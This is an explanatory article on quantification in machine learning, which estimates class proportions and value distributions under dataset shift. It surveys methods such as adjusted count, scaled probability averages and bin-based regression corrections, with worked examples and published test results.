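# María José Ramírez-Quintana's joint work on quantification: estimating class proportions and value distributions when the data change

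## What quantification is, and why counting a classifier's labels goes wrong

Quantification is the machine learning task of estimating what share of an unlabelled batch of items belongs to each class, using labelled examples from elsewhere. A classifier learns from labelled training data to assign a class to each new item. A quantifier learns from the same kind of data but only has to estimate the class proportions for the batch as a whole. Researchers call a class's share of the batch its prevalence. In the numerical version of the task, each item has a value, such as a customer's spending, and the aim is to estimate the average of those values or their whole distribution.

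Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregative quantification for regression*, illustrate the task with a car rental company. The company rates cars as unacceptable, acceptable, good or very good, and it has trained a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, on cars from its usual supplier. About 70% of those were unacceptable. A new supplier has now sent the characteristics of 1,727 cars, and before signing a deal the company wants to know how many of them will be unacceptable. It does not yet need to know which ones. The true number is 557, or 32%. Running the tree over the new batch and counting its labels gives 867, or 50%. The count also puts the wrong class in first place, since most of the new cars that are not unacceptable are acceptable, and these are in fact the largest group. (The data come from a public collection of car ratings, with some fictional elements added.)

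María José Ramírez-Quintana wrote that paper with Antonio Bella, Cèsar Ferri and José Hernández-Orallo, all of them in the ELP research group at the Universitat Politècnica de València. It was their second on quantification. The first, *Quantification via Probability Estimators* (Bella, Ferri and colleagues, 2010), estimated class proportions by averaging and rescaling a classifier's probabilities. The 2014 paper extends quantification to regression, the prediction of numerical values. Bella's doctoral thesis, *Model integration in data mining* (Bella Sanjuán, 2012), which Ferri supervised, explains why quantification is useful in practice. An organisation may need an overall view of a problem, including the resources it will take, before it decides on any individual case.

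### Three ways the data can change

If the new supplier's cars were like the old ones, the company could report 70% without building a model. Quantification matters because the new batch may differ from the training data, which is called dataset shift. In *Learning to Quantify*, a book-length survey of the field, Esuli, Fabris and colleagues (2023) distinguish several kinds of shift by what changes and what stays fixed. Here, x stands for an item's features and y for its class.

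- Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in the class proportions p(y) while the features within each class, p(x|y), keep their distribution. Example: a disease becomes more common, but the people who have it show the same symptoms as before.
- Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs p(x) while p(y|x), the chance that an item with given features belongs to a class, stays the same. Example: a supplier offers more small cars, but a car with given characteristics is as likely to be acceptable as ever.
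- Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) itself. Example: the same news story counts as home news in Britain and as European news in the United States.

In the 2014 paper, Bella and colleagues call the last of these concept drift and set it aside. They group the other two as "distribution shift". The difference between those two matters because a correction that is exact under one can fail under the other.

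### Why a good classifier can give a bad total

The obvious method, which the rental company used, is to label every item and report the share that received each label. This is called classify and count (CC).

CC = items labelled positive / items in the batch

Here "positive" means the class of interest, such as unacceptable cars. Classify and count (CC) gives the exact proportions if the classifier is perfect. In *A Review on Quantification Learning*, González, Castaño and colleagues (2016) think quantification has remained little known mainly because the method's simplicity makes the problem look trivial. Esuli and colleagues report that most teams still counted labels when a research competition on Twitter sentiment asked for class proportions in 2016 and 2017.

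An imperfect classifier produces false positives, which are negatives it labels positive, and false negatives, which are positives it misses. Its count of positives is right whenever the two are equal in number, however many there are. The decision tree in the car example counts 394 good cars, close to the true 403, although it misses 119 good cars and labels 110 "very good" cars as "good". Bella and colleagues imagine shuffling a good model's predictions among the items in a batch. The individual predictions become useless, but their distribution stays the same.

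A worse classifier can also give a better count. Suppose that one classifier makes 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, and another makes 8 false positives and 10 false negatives on the same batch. The second is the better classifier because it makes fewer mistakes, but its count is off by two, while the first classifier's count is exact. As Esuli and colleagues point out, classification measures improve when the sum of the two errors is small, whereas an accurate count needs a small difference between them.

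Ordinary training does not keep that difference small. When a model is uncertain, it makes fewer errors on average by guessing the more common class, so its mistakes tend to favor that class. Esuli and colleagues cite an experiment on 5,148 test sets in which a standard text classifier's ratio of false negatives to false positives averaged 0.109 for the majority class, whereas an unbiased count needs a ratio of 1.

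George Forman, of Hewlett-Packard Labs, named this problem and framed it as a machine-learning task in a series of papers between 2005 and 2008. Statisticians had estimated prevalence long before. Jerzy Neyman in 1938 and Aaron Tenenbein in 1970 studied how to use a small, carefully measured sample to learn about a larger one, often with no change in the distribution and without a trained classifier. Forman asked what one can learn from a classifier when the class proportions have changed. In *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (2005), he trained a classifier on 100 positives and 100 negatives and applied it to batches with different proportions. The classifier scored nearly 90% on the F-measure, a common summary of classification quality, but its counts were consistently biased whenever a batch was not evenly split between positives and negatives.

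Esuli and colleagues show the same bias with film reviews. They trained nine classifiers on samples of 5,000 reviews, with the share of positive reviews ranging from 10% to 90%, and tested each on batches with 0% to 100% positive reviews. The CC estimates fell between the true prevalence and the training prevalence, often much closer to the training prevalence. The rental company's estimate of 50% likewise fell between the true 32% and the training figure of 70%.

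### A two-group example

In an invented example, 1,000 training items fall into two equal groups, A and B. Group A is 80% positive and group B is 20% positive. The classifier can separate the two groups but not the items within each, so it outputs a probability of 0.8 for every item in A and 0.2 for every item in B. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels all of A positive and all of B negative.

In a new batch of 1,000 items, 80% are positive because of label shift. Four out of five positives and one out of five negatives still fall into group A.

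| | Training positives | Training negatives | New positives | New negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (labelled positive) | 400 | 100 | 640 | 40 |
| Group B (labelled negative) | 100 | 400 | 160 | 160 |

On the training data, CC reports 50%, which is correct because 100 false positives offset 100 false negatives. On the new batch, it reports 680 of 1,000 items, or 68%, when the true figure is 80%. Accuracy is still 80%, but the new batch has more positives and fewer negatives, so the classifier makes 160 false negatives and only 40 false positives.

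Choosing the threshold during training so that the two errors balance does not help, because the balance depends on the class proportions of the batch, which are what we want to estimate. Forman calls the idea "ill-conceived" for this reason. In the example, the errors already balance in training, and the count is still wrong. Forman also rejected adding up the classifier's probabilities, the method that the four Valencia researchers later used. The table shows Forman's concern, since 94% of group A and 50% of group B are positive in the new batch, so the outputs 0.8 and 0.2 no longer match the data.

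### Adjusted count

Forman's correction, adjusted count (AC), starts from what stays constant in the example. The true positive rate (tpr) is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive, here 0.8. The false positive rate (fpr) is the share of actual negatives that it labels positive, here 0.2. If p is the unknown prevalence of the positive class in the new batch, the items labelled positive come from two sources:

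CC = tpr × p + fpr × (1 − p)

The first term counts the positives that the classifier catches and the second the negatives that it lets in. Collecting the terms in p gives CC − fpr = (tpr − fpr) × p, and therefore

AC = (CC − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

For the new batch this is (0.68 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8, the true prevalence. The first equation also explains why CC is biased. With these rates, CC equals 0.2 + 0.6p, so it always falls between 20% and 80%. It is correct only when the true prevalence is 50%, and its error grows by 4 points for every 10 points the prevalence moves away from 50%.

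The new batch has no labels, so the two rates have to come from the training data. Forman estimates them by cross-validation, which splits the training set into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The method assumes that the rates are the same in the new batch, which is true under label shift because the items within each class keep the same distribution of features. Esuli and colleagues cite a proof that under this kind of shift AC would return the true prevalence if it were computed on whole populations instead of samples. They also trace the formula back to 1966, when John Gart and Alfred Buck used it in epidemiology to estimate how common a disease was from a screening test with known error rates.

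Rates estimated from real samples contain errors, and dividing by tpr − fpr magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of 3 percentage points in CC becomes 5 points in AC if the difference is 0.6, and 30 points if it is 0.1. If the two rates are equal, the classifier gives no information about the class and the formula divides by zero.

Forman tested the methods on 21 text-classification tasks, with batches that were from 5% to 95% positive. AC did poorly with 10 positive training examples, but with 200 it was competitive with the strongest method, a mixture model whose estimates were off by about 2 points on average. The mixture model finds the blend of the classifier's scores on known positives and known negatives that best fits its scores on the new batch. Even with more training data, CC was accurate only near one particular percentage of positives. Matching the training proportions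 to those of the batch would not have made it reliable either, since for batches that were 20% positive, CC did best with about 30% positives in training.

AC can also return impossible values. If only 15% of a batch falls into group A, the formula gives (0.15 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about −8%. Forman therefore clips the result, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Esuli and colleagues regard this as a poorly justified rule of thumb that can seriously bias the results when the raw value is far below 0 or far above 1. Rare classes are affected most, because the share of items labelled positive can easily drop below the false positive rate. They suggest instead passing the raw values through a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive ones that sum to 1. That seems worse, because it would also change estimates that need no repair. In the two-group example, it would turn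 a correct 80% into about 65%.

The formula can give an estimate far outside the range of 0% to 100%, as it does for the rental company's cars. On its training batch, the tree labelled 88% of the unacceptable cars and 71% of the others "unacceptable". With those rates and the reported 50%, the formula gives −118%, which is clipped to 0%, but the true figure is 32%. On the new batch the tree's actual rates were 100% and 26%, so the two suppliers' cars differed in more than their class proportions.

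## Averaging and rescaling a classifier's probabilities

Many classifiers output a probability as well as a label. If one item gets a probability of 0.51 and another gets 0.99, CC and AC count both as positive. In their 2010 paper, Bella and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had ruled out quantifying with these probabilities "without a deep analysis". They proposed averaging the probabilities over the batch and then rescaling the average.

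### The two formulas

The probability average (PA) is the mean of the classifier's probabilities for the positive class.

PA = sum of the probabilities / items in the batch

For four items with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, PA is 2.2 / 4, or 55%, whereas CC with a threshold of 0.5 gives 50%.

PA is the probabilistic counterpart of CC and has the same weakness. Bella and colleagues acknowledge in the 2014 paper that it generally gives poor results if the share of positives in the batch differs from that in the training data. Forman's doubts about adding up probabilities were justified for the plain average. The scaled probability average (SPA) corrects PA as AC corrects CC. It uses m1, the classifier's mean probability for known positives, and m0, its mean probability for known negatives.

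SPA = (PA − m0) / (m1 − m0)

A perfect classifier would have an m1 of 1 and an m0 of 0. A real classifier's means lie between 0 and 1, and the formula stretches the scale so that m0 becomes 0 and m1 becomes 1.

The formula follows from label shift. If the features within each class keep their distribution, so do the classifier's outputs, because they depend only on the features. The mean output is then still m1 for the positives in the new batch and m0 for the negatives. If p is the unknown prevalence of the positive class,

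PA = m1 × p + m0 × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives SPA. This argument needs only the two means to stay the same, which is a weaker condition than label shift. AC is the special case in which the classifier outputs only 1 or 0, since m1 is then the true positive rate and m0 the false positive rate.

### The two-group example again

The classifier in the two-group example outputs 0.8 for items in group A and 0.2 for items in group B. Four out of five positives are in group A, so m1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Only one out of five negatives is in group A, so m0 is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The new batch has 680 items in group A and 320 in group B, which gives

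PA = 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608

SPA = (0.608 − 0.32) / (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.288 / 0.36 = 0.8

SPA is exactly right, but PA is off by 19 points, which is worse than the 12-point error of CC. The improvement comes entirely from the scaling. The same holds for other batches under label shift:

| True prevalence | CC | PA | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 39.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
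| 80% | 68% | 60.8% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 68% | 100% |

PA does badly because the probabilities reflect the class proportions in the training data. An item in group A gets 0.8 partly because of its features and partly because half of the training items were positive. Every uncertain item therefore pulls the average towards the training prevalence. González and colleagues cite a proof by Dirk Tasche that PA, like CC, overestimates or underestimates prevalence when the class proportions change.

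### What probabilities add to a count

Bella and colleagues argued in 2010 that probabilities capture "a richer view of the problem than methods based on a threshold". An item with a probability of 0.8 counts as positive at any threshold below 0.8, which is 80% of all possible thresholds. PA is therefore the average of CC over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the new batch, CC gives 100% positive for thresholds below 0.2, 68% for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0% for thresholds above 0.8. The average is 0.2 × 100% + 0.6 × 68% + 0.2 × 0%, which is again 60.8%.

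Similarly, m1 and m0 are averages of the true and false positive rates over all thresholds. SPA is therefore an average of the AC estimates at every threshold, each weighted by the difference between the two rates at that threshold. AC is least stable where that difference is small, and SPA gives those thresholds little weight. Forman's median sweep also combines the AC estimates across thresholds, but it takes their median.

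SPA and AC are identical when a classifier has only two outputs, so the two-group example cannot show the benefit. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three groups. The first contains 54% of the positives and 6% of the negatives, the second 40% of each, and the third 6% of the positives and 54% of the negatives. AC has to count the whole middle group as positive or as negative, although an output of 0.5 carries no information about the class here. SPA counts each item in that group as 0.5. In random batches of 50 positives and 50 negatives, the typical error (one standard deviation) is 8.1 percentage points for AC and 6.3 for SPA, assuming the rates and means are known exactly.

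### Estimating the two means

Bella and colleagues define m1 and m0 as averages over the training set. Taken literally, this definition weakens the correction if the classifier has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental details of its training items. A classifier that has memorised those items outputs 1 for every training positive and 0 for every training negative, so m1 is 1, m0 is 0, and SPA equals PA, with no correction. Milder overfitting removes part of the correction. If the means in the two-group example were 0.9 and 0.1 on the training items but still 0.68 and 0.32 on new ones, SPA would give (0.608 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 63.5%, instead of the true 80%.

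The remedy is to calculate the means on labelled items that the classifier has not seen, for example by setting some aside. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), which introduces a Bayesian method called the Precise Quantifier, uses one labelled dataset to train the classifier and another to train the quantifier.

Cross-validation avoids giving up training data. *QuaPy*, by Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani, presents an open-source Python library for quantification, and one version of its code, hosted by their institute, ISTI-CNR, uses cross-validation for AC. The code estimates the error rates from the pooled predictions for the held-out parts, then trains a final classifier on all the training data. The rates describe classifiers trained on slightly less data than the final one, but this is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting.

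### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the items given a probability of 0.8 are positive. In his thesis, Bella Sanjuán examined how the quality of the probabilities affects these methods and how quantification relates to "global calibration". In the 2014 paper, Bella and colleagues say that calibrating the probabilities may help quantification.

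Calibration on the training data does not make PA reliable under label shift. The classifier in the two-group example is perfectly calibrated there, but PA is still off by 19 points on the new batch. PA is accurate only if the mean probability matches the share of positives in the new batch, and training data alone cannot ensure that.

SPA does not need calibrated probabilities. Suppose the classifier's probabilities were too close to 0.5, at 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. PA would fall to 0.536, but m1 and m0 would become 0.56 and 0.44, so SPA would still be 0.096 / 0.12, or 80%. In principle, any score works if its mean differs between the classes. Better probabilities can still reduce the random error by separating the classes more clearly.

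*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) proves that the three problems in its title are equivalent, meaning that a solution to one can be used to solve the others. It also proposes new methods for each problem by adapting techniques from the other two. The two-group example illustrates the equivalence. Someone who knew that 80% of the new batch was positive could use Bayes' rule to update the classifier's outputs from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.5. Conversely, averaging the updated outputs across the batch would give 80% to someone who didn't already know the proportion.

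Neither is known at the start, so in 2002 Marco Saerens and colleagues proposed alternating between the two steps, using a general statistical procedure called expectation-maximization. The first step averages the original probabilities, which gives the PA estimate, 60.8% in the example. Updating the probabilities to fit that prevalence and averaging again gives 67.5%, the next round gives 71.6%, and the estimates converge on 80%. Unlike SPA, this method relies on the original probabilities being calibrated on the training data.

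### When the scaled estimate is consistent

Tasche studied the theory of these corrections in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017). AC is Fisher consistent, meaning that it is exact on whole populations under label shift, for any classifier whose predicted label is not independent of the true class. By the derivation above, SPA is also Fisher consistent if m1 and m0 differ. With samples, the estimate converges on the true prevalence as both the new batch and the labelled data grow. A bigger batch alone is not enough because it doesn't reduce errors in m1 and m0.

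The theory also suggests a check on the label-shift assumption. If the assumption is correct, different classifiers should give the same corrected estimate apart from sampling error, so large differences suggest that something other than the class proportions has changed. Agreement is weaker evidence, because classifiers trained on the same data may make the same error.

Machine-learning researchers have developed similar corrections under the name of black-box shift estimation. The usual aim there is to adapt a classifier to new data, so the method estimates how much more or less common each class has become. In the two-group example, half of the training items are positive. The positives contribute 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34 to the mean probability in training and the negatives contribute 0.16. If positives are now w1 times as common as before and negatives w0 times, the new batch must satisfy

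0.34 × w1 + 0.16 × w0 = 0.608

The probabilities of the negative class give a second equation, 0.16 × w1 + 0.34 × w0 = 0.392. Solving the two equations gives w1 = 1.6 and w0 = 0.4. Multiplying these by the training shares of 50% gives 80% positives and 20% negatives, the same answer as SPA. With two classes, a black-box shift estimator that uses probabilities is therefore equivalent to SPA, and one that uses labels is equivalent to AC. The method extends to more classes, with one equation for each.

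*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* places AC, black-box shift estimators and invariant ratio estimators in a common framework. All of them are closely related to inference in a single Bayesian model of how the data arise. They can all use a biased classifier, because they rely on how its outputs differ between the classes.

### Test results

In the 2010 abstract, Bella and colleagues say only that the scaled average performs "reasonably well". Four years later they described its results as a significant improvement over Forman's methods. In a later benchmark of more than five million runs, no single method was best for two-class problems, and the group with the best average results included Forman's median sweep and mixture model but not the scaled average.

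SPA has not even consistently outperformed PA. González and colleagues report that SPA did better in the 2010 paper and in another study that year by Lei Tang and colleagues, but worse in a 2016 study of Twitter sentiment by Wei Gao and Fabrizio Sebastiani. González and colleagues conclude that the evidence for scaling probabilities is weaker than the evidence for adjusting counts.

SPA can be expected to do poorly when the class proportions hardly change, because PA then has little bias to correct and dividing by m1 − m0 magnifies random error. In the two-group example with batches of 100 items, the typical random error is 2.4 points for PA and 6.7 for SPA. At that batch size, PA is more accurate on average as long as the true prevalence is within about 10 points of the training prevalence. With batches of 1,000 items, that margin shrinks to about 3 points.

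The choice of test batches can therefore determine which method performs best. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) repeats the Twitter study with 5,775 times as many experiments, including some on batches whose class proportions differ from those of the training set. The results were "dramatically different" from the original ones. A quantifier produces only one estimate per batch, so testing it properly takes many batches. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2022) presents a public competition that tests quantifiers this way, with teams estimating class proportions in multiple sets of unlabelled documents.

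### Later names and a conformal variant

PA is now better known as probabilistic classify and count (PCC), and SPA as probabilistic adjusted classify and count (PACC). González and colleagues call them PCC and probabilistic adjusted count, to show the parallel with CC and AC. The R package *Algorithms for Class Distribution Estimation* includes both methods, along with CC, AC, median sweep and expectation-maximization.

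PCC also serves as a baseline for new methods such as MICQ (2025), which uses conformal prediction to judge how well a new item fits a class by comparing it with known examples. MICQ makes this comparison separately for each class, so its statistical guarantees hold within each class, however common that class is. MICQ was more accurate than PCC in experiments that imposed label shift on standard benchmarks. However, PCC makes no correction for label shift, so it is easier to beat in such experiments than PACC would be.

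## Estimating averages and distributions from a regression model

In their 2014 paper, Bella and colleagues imagine a company with a regression model that predicts how much each customer will spend. The company wants to know the average and median spending of a new group of customers, and the share who will spend less than 20 euros. Summarising the model's predictions for the group can give wrong answers even if the model is good, as can summarising a classifier's labels.

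### Four quantification tasks

Bella and colleagues divide quantification into four tasks, depending on whether the output is a class or a number and whether the user wants one summary figure or the whole distribution.

| | One summary figure | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The most common class | The share of each class |
| Regression | The mean or median | How the values spread over their range |

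Estimating a summary figure takes less information than estimating a distribution, and a method that does well at one task may do poorly at another. An estimated distribution can have the right mean but the wrong shape, and estimated class proportions can be nearly correct but still show the wrong class as the largest.

The 2014 methods address the two regression tasks. They need only a model that outputs one number per item, which is what most data-mining software produces.

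### Why predictions bunch together

Most regression techniques minimise the squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. Suppose that among mothers with the same recorded features, half have babies of 2 kg and half have babies of 3 kg. The model has to predict the same weight for all these babies, and 2.5 kg gives the smallest average squared error. The predictions then have the right average but the wrong distribution, since no baby weighs 2.5 kg.

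In general, if a model makes the best possible predictions under squared error,

variance of true values = variance of predictions + average variance among items with the same features

The predictions therefore vary less than the true values unless the features determine the value completely.

The paper's main example, which uses real data with some fictional elements, is a maternity ward that wants to forecast birth weights. The ward has trained a regression tree on its own high-risk pregnancies, where the babies weighed 2.50 kg on average. It applies the tree to a group of women from another hospital, whose babies will average 3.39 kg. The predictions average only 2.98 kg, and their standard deviation is 0.28 kg, about half the true 0.54 kg. Only 48% of the babies weigh between 2.5 and 3.5 kg, but 93% of the predictions fall in that range.

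### Copying, aggregating and one global correction

The simplest baseline, which the paper calls TT, assumes that nothing has changed and copies the training distribution. For the maternity ward, it gives a mean of 2.50 kg.

Regress and sum (RS) averages the model's predictions for the new batch. Regress and splice, also abbreviated RS, uses the same predictions as an estimate of the whole distribution. Both are counterparts of classify and count (CC).

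Adjusted regress and sum (aRS) adds a single correction to RS, based on how far the model's average prediction was off in training.

aRS = RS + alpha × (mean of training values − mean of training predictions)

The multiplier alpha makes the correction stronger or weaker. The paper illustrates the formula by fitting a straight line to data from the curve y = x³. The training values average 0.071 and the line's predictions for them average 0.031, so the correction is 0.04 if alpha is 1. In a new batch with a true mean of 0.44, RS gives 0.25 and aRS gives 0.29.

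The correction is often close to zero, because many regression techniques match the training mean almost exactly. The ward's tree does, as its predictions average 2.50 kg in training. aRS would leave the tree's forecast about 0.4 kg too low, whatever the value of alpha.

Bella and colleagues modelled aRS on adjusted count (AC) and the scaled probability average (SPA), but AC and SPA also stretch the scale by dividing, and a closer counterpart would do the same. When the true mean rose by 0.89 kg, the mean prediction rose by only 0.48 kg. If the tree behaves like a least-squares fit, the standard deviations in training (0.50 kg for the predictions and 0.61 kg for the true weights) imply that predictions rise by about 0.67 kg per kilogram of true weight. Dividing 0.48 by 0.67 and adding the result to the training mean of 2.50 kg gives 3.21 kg, much closer to the true 3.39 kg.

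### Correcting each bin separately

A model that pulls its predictions towards the centre overestimates low values and underestimates high ones, so no single correction suits both. The paper's main proposal is to correct different parts of the range separately:

1. Sort the training items by their true values and divide them into bins.
2. For each bin, calculate the mean true value and the mean prediction. The first minus the second is the bin's bias.
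3. Place each new item in the bin that contains its prediction, and replace the prediction with an adjusted value.

adjusted value = mean prediction in the bin + alpha × the bin's bias

An example in the paper has three bins:

| Bin | Range | Mean true value | Mean prediction | Bias | Adjusted, alpha = 1 | Adjusted, alpha = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
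| Middle | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 1.07 |
| High | Above 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

(The paper's text gives the high bin's bias as 0.11 by mistake, although its result of 0.95 is correct.)

With an alpha of 1, the adjusted value is the bin's true mean in training. Bella and colleagues use an alpha of 5 because they expect errors to be larger on new data. In this example, an alpha of 5 reverses the order of some predictions. A prediction of 0.78 rises to 1.07, while a prediction of 0.80 rises only to 0.95. The bins stay in order only if alpha is below about 3.7.

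A reversal does not necessarily make the average inaccurate, but it undermines the authors' suggestion that the adjusted values can also be used as predictions for individual items. The size of the correction also affects the average. If 20% of a batch falls into the low bin, 30% into the middle and 50% into the high bin, the estimated mean is 0.69 with an alpha of 1 and 0.85 with an alpha of 5.

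The paper tests three ways of forming the bins: equal width, equal frequency (the same number of training items in each) and k-means clustering, which groups nearby values. The number of bins is log2(n + 1) for n training items, or about 7 for 100 items. The paper swaps the definitions of equal width and equal frequency. This seems to be a slip, since a later passage uses "equal frequency" in the normal sense, and so do Esuli and colleagues (2023) when they restate the method in the chapter *Advanced Topics*.

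### Restoring the spread

The last step is kernel smoothing, which blurs the estimated values into a wider distribution. The method increases the blurring until the variance of the estimates matches that of the true values. The new batch's true values are unknown, so in practice the target variance has to come from the training data. This works only if the new batch's values are about as spread out as the training values.

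Smoothing can widen a distribution but can't narrow one that is already too wide. In the birth-weight example, k-means bins with local correction give a mean of 3.52 kg, much closer to the true 3.39 kg than the RS estimate. But after the standard smoothing, the standard deviation is 1.02 kg, nearly twice the true figure, and the estimated share of babies between 2.5 and 3.5 kg is 21%.

Bella and colleagues also report an estimate of 45%, close to the true 48%, which they got by assuming a normal distribution around the estimated mean with a standard deviation of 0.60 kg. They describe this as an ad hoc smoothing, and they tested a different procedure on other datasets.

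Another way to avoid bunching is to use a model that outputs a full probability distribution for each item and then average those distributions, much as the probability average (PA) does for classes. Bella and colleagues excluded these models because many overfit small datasets and some accept only one or two input variables.

### Test results

Bella and colleagues tested the methods on 35 datasets of 27 to 5,875 items each. They used five regression techniques: linear regression, a regression tree, a support vector machine, nearest neighbours and a Gaussian process. They repeated each combination 100 times, for a total of 17,500 runs per method.

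To create a shift, they sorted each dataset by its true values and drew half of the items for the test batch, giving higher values a greater chance of selection. They trained on the other half, so high values were more common in the test batch than in the training set.

For means and medians, the score is the squared error divided by the variance of the training values, so a score of 1 means the estimate is off by one standard deviation of those values. For distributions, the score is a Cramér–von Mises statistic, which reflects the gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions across the whole range. The paper's stated range for this statistic is 0 to about 4/3 for large samples, but the printed formula would give 50 for two non-overlapping samples of 100. The distribution scores are therefore more useful for ranking the methods than as absolute measures.

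The average scores with smoothing were as follows (lower is better):

| Method | Mean | Median | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT (copy the training data) | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| RS (unadjusted predictions) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| aRS (one global correction) | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| EF (equal-frequency bins, no correction) | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| aEF (equal-frequency bins, local correction) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

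Adjusted equal-frequency bins (aEF) had the best average score on all three tasks. For the mean, aEF beat RS on 29 datasets, lost on 5 and tied on 1, and it improved the average score for all five regression techniques. Its lead was smaller for the median, with 20 wins, 9 losses and 6 ties. Equal-width and k-means bins with local correction also beat RS on average.

A score of 0.40 is still a large error, equivalent to missing the mean by about 0.63 training standard deviations. In 27% of individual runs, RS was closer to the true mean than aEF did. The regression technique also mattered, since RS with a regression tree scored 0.48, better than aEF with nearest neighbours at 0.52.

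Binning without a correction made the estimates of the mean worse, because it replaces each prediction with an average that the model has already pulled towards the centre. The improvement in aEF therefore comes from combining bins with a correction.

The global correction had mixed effects. aRS estimated the mean better than RS in 10,407 runs and worse in 6,524, but its average score was slightly worse because some of its errors were large. With the Gaussian process, it raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.90.

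Smoothing barely changed the estimates of the mean, but it cut the distribution error of RS from 0.60 to 0.22. It also cut the error of TT from 0.85 to 0.43. TT copies the training data and so already has the training spread, which means that restoring the spread can't fully explain the improvement.

### The choice of alpha and other limits

Bella and colleagues chose an alpha of 5 after trying values from 0 to 7 on 10 of the same 35 datasets. The results on those 10 are therefore not an independent test of that choice.

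A more serious problem is that the tests only included shifts towards higher values. Models tend to underestimate high values, so the upper bins usually have a positive bias, and a larger alpha raises the estimated mean of a batch with many high values. A larger alpha therefore had an advantage in these tests. No batch had lower values or an unchanged distribution, so the tests can't show whether an alpha of 5 would overcorrect in those cases.

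The authors call the work a first attempt and acknowledge that good estimates still depend on a good regression model. They also note that the new methods do worse than RS for some datasets and techniques, with no known way to predict which, and that the estimated distributions can miss asymmetry or multiple peaks. They suggest that alpha could vary with the problem, the regression technique and the quantification method.

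The methods also give no margin of error. The Precise Quantifier in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* does, but for class proportions. Its developers also found that equal-frequency bins were more robust than equal-width bins to systematic biases in a classifier's scores, which fits the strong results for aEF.

### The indirect route through classification

Bella and colleagues also turned the numerical problem into a classification problem by treating each bin as a class. They trained a classifier and estimated the class shares with one of three methods from Forman, including AC and median sweep. They then multiplied each bin's estimated share by the bin's mean value in the training data and added up the results.

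With an alpha of 1, the direct method counts how many predictions fall into each bin and assigns each bin the mean of its true training values. This amounts to classify and count (CC) with bins as classes, and it has the same weakness. Predictions bunch together, so the middle bins get too many items. An alpha of 5 compensates by changing the value assigned to each bin, whereas adjusted count (AC) corrects the share of items in each bin.

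AC estimated the mean better than RS in 65% of 70,000 comparisons when it used equal-width bins, but in only 39% when it used equal-frequency bins. The authors found the results better than expected but hard to interpret, because the two methods use different models. The comparisons were with RS, so they don't show whether AC would beat aEF.

### Later methods

Esuli and colleagues describe the 2014 paper as "foundational work with little follow-up". The closest later research is on continuous target shift, which is label shift with a numerical output.

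Like black-box shift estimation, these methods give each output value a weight that estimates how much more or less common the value has become. Researchers often use these weights to retrain the prediction model, but they can also use them to solve both regression tasks. The weighted training values estimate the new distribution, and their weighted average estimates the new mean.

With two classes, two equations are enough to find the weights. A numerical output can take infinitely many values, and small errors in the data can produce large errors in the weights. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ReTaSA*, stabilise the solution by penalising weights that stray far from 1. They tested the method on two real datasets:

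- **Baseball players:** The model predicted height from weight, with outfielders as the new batch. The estimated weights reduced its squared error by 6.7%, compared with 12.7% for weights calculated from the players' actual heights.
- **Weather in Szeged, Hungary:** The model predicted temperature from humidity. It was trained on January to October and tested on November and December, so the shift ran downwards. The average reduction was 19.6%, compared with 35.6% for weights based on the actual temperatures, but results varied widely from year to year.

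Kim and colleagues compared their method with two earlier weighting methods but not with the 2014 bins, so the results don't show whether their method or the bins estimate a batch's mean better. Their method requires the new batch's values to lie within the training range. The bins don't, since a large alpha can push estimates beyond that range, but nothing ensures those estimates are right.

*Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) is closer to the 2014 paper's aim, because it estimates the mean, median and other quantiles of an unlabelled population. It uses separate models for the weights and for how the output depends on the features, and it allows both to be misspecified. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) notes that this approach avoids estimating the weights directly, which is the hardest part of the problem. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised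 Domain Adaptation* (2025) also estimates properties of an unlabelled population, and aims to use the available data as efficiently as possible.

Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, prove the first explicit bounds on how fast the estimated weights approach the true ones as the data grow. The 2014 methods have no comparable guarantee. The rate of convergence depends on how regular the weights are. In an intermediate case, halving the bound on the error takes 16 times as much data, and even in the most favourable cases it takes about 4 times as much. The estimates are least reliable when different output values occur with nearly the same features, because it is then hard to tell from the unlabelled batch which value has become more common.

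## Which kinds of dataset shift the methods withstand

Adjusted count (AC) and the scaled probability average (SPA) are exact under label shift because the classifier's outputs keep the same distribution within each class. Covariate shift breaks that condition. Suppose 90% of a new batch in the two-group example falls into group A, and group A is still 80% positive and group B still 20%. The true prevalence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.

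| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Classify and count (CC) | 90% |
| Probability average (PA) | 74% |
| AC | 117% (100% after clipping) |
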